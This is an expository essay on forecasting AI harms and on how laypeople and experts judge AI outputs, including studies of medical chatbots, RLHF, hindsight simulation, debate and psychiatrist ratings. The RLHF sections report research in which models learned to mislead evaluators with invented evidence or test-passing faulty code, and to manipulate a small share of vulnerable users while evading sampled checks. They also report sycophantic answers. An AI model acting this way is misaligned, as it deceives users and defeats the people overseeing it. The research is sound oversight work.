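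Across all resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse and would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock found something similar in politics. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, although even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. For someone relying on predictions, asking several experts is better than looking for the best one.

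In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts expected much faster progress than the public did and much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and the institute found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry or policy. Experts have underestimated progress before, which is some reason to adjust their forecasts upwards. The company leaders may be right, but they have a financial interest in people believing them.

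Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the variation in experts' forecasts came about equally from each expert's own uncertainty and from disagreement between experts. For example, if one expert predicts that AI will do 20% of some kind of work and another predicts 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average variance within the forecasts and the variance between the two central predictions are both 100. Knowing which expert to trust would remove the disagreement but not that expert's own uncertainty.

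Median forecasts can hide disagreement among forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for a set of very hard programming problems were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI systems to solve at least 60% of them by 2030.

The wording of a question can also mislead. The panel members predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented these shares as the probabilities of each scenario, and corrected its report after readers objected. Someone who is sure that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" may still think that rapid progress has almost no chance of happening.

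### From benchmarks to harms

The fact that experts have underestimated AI progress doesn't mean they also underestimate its harms. Benchmark scores are unusually easy to forecast and check, because the test stays the same and the developer publishes the result. Harms depend on much more than what a model can do. If a new chatbot gives the wrong drug dose half as often but people ask it three times as many questions about doses, the number of wrong doses rises by 50%, so a forecaster who predicted the improvement in accuracy perfectly could still get the harm wrong.

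Predictions of harm can also change what happens. If a company reads an alarming forecast and fixes the problem, the forecaster's score gets worse because her warning prevented the harm. Before anyone can score a forecast, someone must decide whether AI caused the harm, and a single stroke isn't enough to establish that, as the blood-thinner example showed.

The 2022 tournament allows a limited test of whether skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants were about as worried as the others. Short-run skill may still be useful for judging long-run risks, but we can't yet use it to decide which side to believe. More questions from the tournament will resolve in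 2030, but even a good record over eight years would not resolve the philosophical doubts about distant consequences.

### A panel of 272 specialists

Most AI harms have no scored forecasts, so researchers ask people for their opinions. The largest expert comparison of different risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 specialists from 37 countries. Each specialist rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 that ranged from toxic content to AI systems pursuing their own goals.

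For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", for the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no further protections against AI risks and once assuming that they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

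Without further protections, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They rated dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people or help develop weapons, highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. With pragmatic protections, both estimates fell to about 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

Losses of $100 billion are enough to count as a catastrophe, so these numbers are not predictions of mass death. The experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, and their separate estimates can't simply be combined to find it. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the total would be about 85%, but the risks are probably not independent. At most one of the two assumptions about protections will turn out to be true, so at most one set of forecasts can be scored.

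The experts mostly agreed that the likely harm was "substantial", the middle level. They disagreed much more about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical precedent, such as AI systems acting against human goals. They had read each other's reasons over three rounds, so this disagreement is unlikely to be a simple misunderstanding.

Of the roughly 210 panel members whose region Saeri and colleagues report, 79% were from North America or Europe, 17 people were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. About two-thirds of the panel were men, and only nine people said they worked at a frontier AI company. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, while 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. The experts judged users and other members of the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all of these risks, but the panel included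 only people with professional experience or publications in the field.

Specialists who chose to study AI risks and to answer a long survey about them may also be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The panel's figures are best read as a ranking of what risk specialists fear, since nobody has tested whether events to which they gave a 10% chance happen 10% of the time.

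### AI experts who are less worried than the public

Choosing experts in a different way gives different results. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out in 2024. One covered 5,410 adults representative of the US population, and the other covered 1,013 people in the United States who had published or presented at one of 21 AI conferences.

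Among these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. The experts also have more to gain, and 76% expected AI to benefit them personally.

Pew's experts were conference speakers who could have worked on anything from business applications to ethics, while the Delphi panel consisted of people who study what can go wrong with AI. A headline such as "experts worry less than the public" therefore means little without a description of the experts. Views also differed within Pew's sample, where 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect. Pew did not weight the expert sample, so its figures describe only the experts who responded.

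The experts and the public had similar levels of concern about several harms. Seventy per cent of the experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were that concerned about biased decisions. The public was much more likely than the experts to be this concerned about job losses (56% against 25%) and about people having less connection with one another (57% against 37%).

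Experts were sometimes more pessimistic than the public. In Pew's survey, 62% of the experts but only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck drivers. The experts may have been thinking of self-driving vehicles that most people had never seen. Or they may have been too optimistic about the technology, as the tournament's experts were about the cost of green hydrogen. Pew asked about a period that runs to 2044, so it is too early to tell who was right.

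### Harms that laypeople add and harms they miss

A questionnaire that lists harms in advance can't reveal harms its designers didn't think of. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, argue that biased judgement may lead experts to narrow the range of harms considered. In their method, people and a language model read short stories about biased AI systems in medical diagnosis and hiring. A story might describe a system trained on data that included too few patients from some groups. The readers then list the harms that might follow for a patient, a job applicant or someone else with a stake in the system. Their answers varied with the setting and the person's role. The method collects plausible harms, and later observation would be needed to find out which of them occur.

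In *Particip-AI*, a 2024 study, Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked 295 American laypeople to think of uses for an imaginary AI system much like the chatbots of the time, and for a more powerful one five to ten years later. Each participant then picked one use and described the harm it could do if it failed or someone misused it, as well as the harm of never developing it.

The participants mentioned harms that complemented the experts' lists, such as a loss of trust in AI and in institutions, and they saw a need for regulation to protect mental health. They also considered the harm of going without a technology, which lists of AI risks usually leave out. Their final verdict on a use was more closely related to what they expected from not developing it than to what they expected from developing it.

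Three researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers into themes, and GPT-4 sorted the rest. On the questions about harm, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers with a kappa of 0.62 to 0.67. This is good enough to show which themes came up, but not to count them precisely.

In the Delphi study, overreliance on AI ranked 8th out of 24 risks when all the experts chose the three that concerned them most, but 20th by severity. The harms that laypeople add may also help explain this difference. The description of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but the severity scale's ten kinds of harm, which include property damage and loss of privacy, do not include mental health. Some experts may therefore have worried about a harm that they could not easily record on the scale. Saeri and colleagues mention this kind of gap in the scale as one possible explanation. Another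 is that people rated severity only for risks they knew about but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

Laypeople miss other things. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans stories about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, the reader is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks Waso for nut-free recipes. The 24 stories illustrated 12 ways in which AI systems and the people around them fail. Eight specialists checked which failure each story showed, and their answers led the researchers to reclassify two of the stories.

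Many participants knew about failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They were often unaware of failures that start with the developer's decisions, such as collecting data in a harmful way, which is unsurprising since users don't see the data. Being unaware of a harm doesn't mean being indifferent to it, and participants named a wide range of risks once they had a concrete situation to think about.

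Li and colleagues also left the energy and other resources that AI systems consume off their list of failures, because these rarely show up in a single conversation. Their study therefore can't show whether laypeople overlook environmental harm. The omission shows that research that starts with one person and one chatbot can easily exclude harms that arise only from many uses together.

### How likely and how bad

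Two people can be equally concerned about a harm for opposite reasons. One may think AI has a 10% chance of taking his job and that losing it would ruin him. The other may think it has an 80% chance of taking hers but that she would find another job in a month.

In a scored forecast, everyone estimates only how likely the same event is, so how they value it shouldn't affect their answers. The forecasters who gave an AI a 2% chance of winning a gold medal and those who gave it 9% disagreed about the facts.

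The Delphi study used a fixed scale to define how bad each outcome was, so that the experts would only have to estimate its probability. This worked only in part. Saeri and colleagues point out that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, though both death tolls count as catastrophic. One expert may also have been thinking of deaths and another of financial losses, in which case they estimated the probabilities of different events.

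The average severity scores also combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. If the experts were certain that a harm would fall halfway between levels 3 and 4, it would score 3.5. A harm with a 62.5% chance of reaching level 5 and a 37.5% chance of staying at level 1 would also score 3.5, though most people would plan for it very differently. In the results, false information scored 3.44 and dangerous capabilities scored 3.49, but the estimated chance of catastrophe was 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

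Pew's question about concern also combines how likely people think a harm is with how much it would trouble them, but for jobs Pew asked about expectations separately. Among the public, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 56% were highly concerned about job losses. Among the experts, 39% expected fewer jobs and 25% were highly concerned. Different expectations therefore explain part of the gap in concern. The experts also seem less troubled by the losses they do expect, perhaps because few of them think their own jobs are at risk. These are group totals, though, so the people who expected losses may not be the ones who were concerned about them. A proper test would compare each person's two answers.

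Mun, Jiang and colleagues asked each participant how bad it would be if a use of AI went ahead and had the harmful effects that participant had described. This measures severity separately from likelihood, although each participant rated a different harm. Li and colleagues asked how likely people thought various failures were. None of these studies asked the same laypeople and experts to judge both the severity and the likelihood of the same set of harms, so they can't show how much of the disagreement between the two groups comes from each judgement.

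Some people object to a use of AI whatever its consequences. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 Americans whether developers should build certain AI systems, and why. About 84% of the answers favoured personal health systems, such as one that gives medical advice, and 59% favoured systems that would replace workers. Only 38% favoured an AI that teaches elementary school children. When people rejected a use, they often appealed to a rule or value, such as the need for human empathy, rather than to costs and benefits. Participants agreed with each other more when they reasoned in the same way.

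If a parent believes that only a person should teach small children, an expert showing that pupils taught by AI get better marks won't change her mind. Hearing from teachers and other parents might, which is one reason some governments convene panels of citizens who hear from experts and then deliberate.

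## Experiments in which lay people judge AI outputs

Surveys measure what people expect from AI in general. In an experiment, researchers can show people specific answers from an AI system, including some that specialists have marked as wrong, and test whether they can identify the wrong ones. Most of these experiments test whether people notice errors, and few require them to predict the consequences of a bad answer.

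### Inaccurate medical answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 patient questions, and doctors' replies to them, from the telemedicine site HealthTap. They generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, an early language model. Four physicians judged 56% of the AI answers accurate.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know where the air comes from.

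In the first of three experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, 96 people imagined that they were the patient and rated answers without knowing the source.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
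| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The inaccurate AI answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers, with no significant difference on any of these measures. Participants failed to notice the errors. The experiment did not test whether they could predict what would happen to a patient who followed an answer they had been told was wrong.

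The word "overtrust" may overstate the finding, for two reasons. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than either kind of AI answer, so their ratings may partly reflect how clearly the answers were written. The accuracy labels are also questionable. An AI answer counted as inaccurate if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have had no definite error. The physicians who produced the labels also knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians grade the answers without knowing the source, and these physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers as about equally accurate.

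In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labeled the answers shown to 100 people as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by an AI. People trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The label made no significant difference to their trust in the inaccurate ones.

### Using a chatbot to decide what to do

Besides grading an answer, a person with a real symptom must decide what to tell the chatbot, make sense of its reply and then act. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults.

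Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used an internet search or their own knowledge.

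Given the full scenarios, the models identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did equally well on the course of action but had 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users had identified one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

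In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out information. Patients who don't know that a stiff neck matters, for example, are unlikely to mention it. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 of the opening messages lacked information the model needed. In seven of those 16 conversations, the user supplied more later.

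Participants also did only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant. As in the experiments with GPT-3's answers, people failed to notice errors.

Participants in every group also tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. They may have failed to predict what would happen if they waited, but they may equally have got the condition wrong. Someone who mistakes a brain haemorrhage for a migraine may predict the course of a migraine correctly. The trial can't separate these explanations because participants were not asked how dangerous a correctly named condition was.

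Some errors were invisible to any single user. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Either might have become suspicious after seeing both replies, but only the researchers could compare them.

Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with better ones. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them will also do better. The trial gives some reason for doubt, because participants got far less medical information from the models than the models could already provide.

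### When training rewards approval

Developers also use lay judgements to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, the model learns their mistakes too.

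The share of answers that raters approve is

A = c × a_right + (1 − c) × a_wrong

where c is the share of answers that are correct, a_right is the chance that a rater approves a correct answer, and a_wrong is the chance that he approves an incorrect one. Suppose half the answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the others. A is then 60%. A model can raise this to 72% by getting 80% of its answers right. It can also get there with no improvement in accuracy, by making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 64% of them. Training on approval rewards both equally, and the second may be easier to learn.

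Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models can learn to mislead human evaluators without anyone intending it. They used standard RLHF to train models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing short programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct. The training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models learned, for example, to invent or cherry-pick evidence from a passage, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried reviewer would run. The people who checked the programs knew how to code, so the problem isn't confined to laypeople.

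In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Someone checking a random sample of conversations would mostly miss the manipulation.

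### Rating an answer after its outcome

Wen and colleagues' reviewers might have found the errors with more time, because everything they needed was in the passage or the program. But people rating advice often lack the relevant facts because the outcome hasn't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose telling raters how things turned out before asking for a rating. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses simulated outcomes in training so that no real person has to experience them.

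Their main setting is an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, say a television with 8K resolution, and can choose between three options or buy nothing. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. The training then runs as follows:

1. The customer asks the chatbot about the products and makes a decision.
2. A language model that serves as the simulator works out what follows, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
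3. The rater sees this outcome along with the conversation, and says which of two such shopping experiences was more satisfactory.
4. The training strengthens the kind of answer that led to the preferred experience.

Ordinary RLHF skips the second step, so the rater has to guess the outcome from what the chatbot said. The chatbot can raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic. It can't mislead the simulator this way, because the simulator predicts the state of the product without relying on the conversation. MONA, the training method described earlier, relies on the overseer's foresight instead.

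Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77. Another language model played both the customer and the rater during training. With ordinary RLHF, one version of the chatbot earned nearly perfect satisfaction ratings, while its average true utility fell to −0.71, compared with 0.18 when it was trained with simulated hindsight.

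They then tested two finished chatbots, one trained in each way, on 200 people recruited online. Each person went through one shopping scenario and rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product had the required feature, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
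|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. After they learned it, their ratings differed by more than a full point, or about 0.8 standard deviations. They had no trouble weighing the harm once they knew about it. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

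Raters can judge a harm after it happens, instead of having to predict it, when it appears soon, is easy to recognise and falls on the raters themselves. Buying a television that turns out to lack 8K resolution is an example of such a harm.

### What the simulation has to get right

The participants in the human study saw the true outcomes, so the study doesn't test whether people can learn from simulated ones. In training, the outcomes were simulated, but the rater was a language model. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with those of people in ten scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time, but shopping for a required feature is a simple task. In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones, and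 their results were of little or no use for predicting which scenarios real people would find hard.

The simulator itself need not be perfect. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. A simple calculation shows why some error is tolerable. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, and the simulator reports the wrong outcome with probability q. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest one has it and the customer buys it, the apparent utility averages

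q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

An honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing, which has a utility of 0. Lying therefore has a higher expected utility only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time. Random mistakes are rarely that frequent, but systematic ones can be. If the simulator always treats a certain brand as having 8K resolution, q is 1 for that brand and training rewards the lie.

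Medical advice would be much harder to simulate. For the man on apixaban, the simulator's designers would have to guess whether half the dose causes more strokes. Even if they correctly assumed one extra stroke or clot a year for every 1,200 patients, 10,000 simulated patients would have only about eight extra events in a year. Nearly every rater would see a patient who was fine and whose bruises had faded.

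The simulation also has to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal ones as the simulated period gets longer, but the proof assumes that each step counts for less than the one before. If each step counts 90% as much, the outcomes after the first 50 steps can make up only about 0.5% of the total. A cancer that appears after that hardly matters in the calculation, however bad it is for the patient.

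Raters see what happened, but not what would have happened otherwise. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight told him that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. He bought the $950 model and found that it had adjustable racks, so he had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues report this small harm by omission as a failure of their method.

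### What different judges think to check

Raters can check only for problems that occur to them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write down what a good answer should contain, first after reading only the question and again after reading three AI answers. The lay users had previously received help from a dietitian or tutor. Five language models did the same task.

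The dietitians wrote requirements that went well beyond the question. For a breakfast cereal, one required less than 20% of the recommended daily limit of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and for protein. Lay users wanted a clear list of ingredients, plain language and food they could afford. The language models' requirements mostly repeated the question in general terms, such as "clear, actionable dietary advice".

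On average, each dietitian wrote 1.2 criteria about the safety of a diet before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards. The lay users wrote none at either stage. The models started with 1.2 and added only 0.2, even though one of the answers recommended diets that a dietitian then ruled out as potentially harmful. Lay users did care about health, writing at least as many criteria as the dietitians about general health considerations, but they apparently didn't expect the advice itself to be dangerous.

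Before seeing any answers, the dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about questions the AI should ask the user, such as what he had eaten in the past. The lay users and the models wrote none at that stage. This fits the Oxford trial, where people didn't know what information the chatbot needed.

After reading the answers, all three groups began to add criteria requiring features the answers already had, such as clear headings or bullet points. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that specialists write their criteria before they see any output. Each group had only five people per subject, so the exact numbers mean little, and nobody tested whether answers that met the dietitians' criteria would have helped patients more. Still, the comparison suggests that user satisfaction surveys will miss some dangers, however many users they include.

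### Help from critiques and debates

Lay judges might do better if an AI system pointed out what to look at. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Critiques make the task easier because people can check whether an alleged flaw is real instead of having to notice it themselves. However, when OpenAI later tested a critic for computer code with professional reviewers, the critic caught many bugs but also reported some that did not exist.

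Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the judge could supervise systems that knew much more than he did.

In an early test, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave readers short human-written arguments for a right and a wrong answer to hard questions about a long text. The arguments did not make the readers more accurate. Later experiments hid the text from the judges and allowed longer exchanges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues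 replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question.

In both experiments, the debaters could quote the hidden text, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judge had some facts to trust completely. This helps a judge notice errors in a summary or report. A debate about whether a chatbot will make depressed people put off seeing a doctor has no such text to quote, because the outcome is in the future.

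More recent studies have used real-world questions, with mixed results. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. Their judgements of factual claims were about 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after a conversation with a single system. Sceptics also improved, but less than participants with mainstream views.

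*Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (Recchia et al., 2025) tested simple aids for people judging answers from an AI system they knew was usually right but sometimes wrong, as is normal with a good chatbot. None of the aids improved overall accuracy, although showing arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched a question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was incorrect. The researchers also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging data and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models of the time did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

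The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check factual claims with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it gave its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it when it showed them only the search results and evidence it had found. Lay judges seem to benefit more from facts they can check than from another opinion, but someone still has to find those facts.

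### Harms to people other than the rater

Participants in the medical and shopping experiments played the person whom a bad answer would harm, so they had good reason to object to it once they understood it. People harmed by an answer they didn't ask for, such as the infant whose parent ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening, are not in that position.

A landlord might ask a chatbot for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving before the lease ends. He will rate a menacing letter highly, and even more highly after the tenant has left, because he still judges it by his own interests when he knows what happened. A simulator would help only if the tenant, or someone who took the tenant's interests into account, rated the letter.

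*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI system. Those whose system took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. The other person in the conflict did not rate the answers. The experiments measured what participants intended to do and did not track what later happened to the relationships.

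Other users set out to do harm, and are satisfied when the model helps. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that most safety tests treat people as outside judges of a model's answers and rarely measure how much harm someone could do with the model's help. They propose comparing people who work alone with ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people who work with the system. The main measure is

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

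If 4% of people can complete a dangerous task with a search engine and 12% can with the model, the ratio U is 3. If nobody can do it without the model, U has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model gives people a new ability. They want such studies to be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect, because missing one is worse than a false alarm.

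Because the participants can't build a real weapon, they do a safer task that resembles it, and the researchers have to show that success at the task predicts success at building the weapon. Researchers measure what the participants can do, and people who know the field must decide how much harm that would cause, so the participants themselves don't judge anything.

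## Rating studies in which specialists judge AI outputs

Developers use specialists' ratings to train models, and researchers use them to check whether other judges, human or AI, are right. Both uses require the specialists to agree with one another reasonably well. If one psychiatrist gives a chatbot's answer a 2 and another gives it a 4, a developer who treats either score as correct is choosing between them arbitrarily.

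### Measuring agreement on a scale

For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often measure inter-rater reliability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = between / (between + within)

where "between" is the variance between items and "within" is the variance among different people's ratings of the same item. Suppose raters score chatbot answers from 1 to 5, with a variance of 0.3 between answers and 0.9 within them. The ICC is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 0.25. Three-quarters of the variation depends on who did the rating, or on that person's mood that day.

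Averaging several raters helps if their errors are independent. With three raters, the variance within items falls to a third of 0.9, which is 0.3, and the reliability of the average is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.5. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

where R is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters.

A low ICC can occur even when raters give similar scores. If the answers had differed more, with a variance of 2.7, the same disagreement among raters would have given an ICC of 2.7 / 3.6, or 0.75. Raters who see only fairly good answers will therefore look less reliable than raters who see a mixture of excellent and dangerous ones.

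Averaging makes sense when people make random mistakes. One rater overlooks a warning, another misreads a dose, and the errors partly cancel. But suppose half of all psychiatrists believe that a chatbot must always say it isn't a professional, and give any answer without that statement a 2. The other half think recommending professional help is enough, and give the same answer a 4. A large panel will reliably average about 3, a score that nobody gave. The formula shows reliability rising with panel size in both cases, because it depends only on how much the raters differ, not on why.

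### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested how well specialists agree in a field where a bad answer can contribute to a death. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, drinking and ADHD. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user says his after-work routine has become more "elaborate", while another says outright that he is drinking much more. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, producing 360 answers.

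Three psychiatrists with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience rated every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Before rating the answers, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. By a common convention, an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.40 indicates poor agreement between raters, and one of 0.75 or more indicates excellent agreement.

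| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean from A | Mean from B | Mean from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
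| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors | 0.269 | 0.525 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was poor on every factor, perhaps partly because the answers were fairly similar in quality. On the two harm factors, most average scores were above 4, which left little real difference for the raters to agree on.

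The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. In both cases, their scores differed from the group's average by about 0.60 points. They disagreed least about ADHD, at 0.46 points. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale. The pattern is clearer among the ten most disputed answers, seven of which concerned suicide or self-harm.

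The largest disagreement was about boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits and when it advised seeing a professional. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 96% of those that A gave a 4. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of reliability that corrects for chance, was −0.203 for the three raters on this factor, which is worse than chance. They could get a negative alpha without ranking the answers in opposite orders. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had rated any answer above another.

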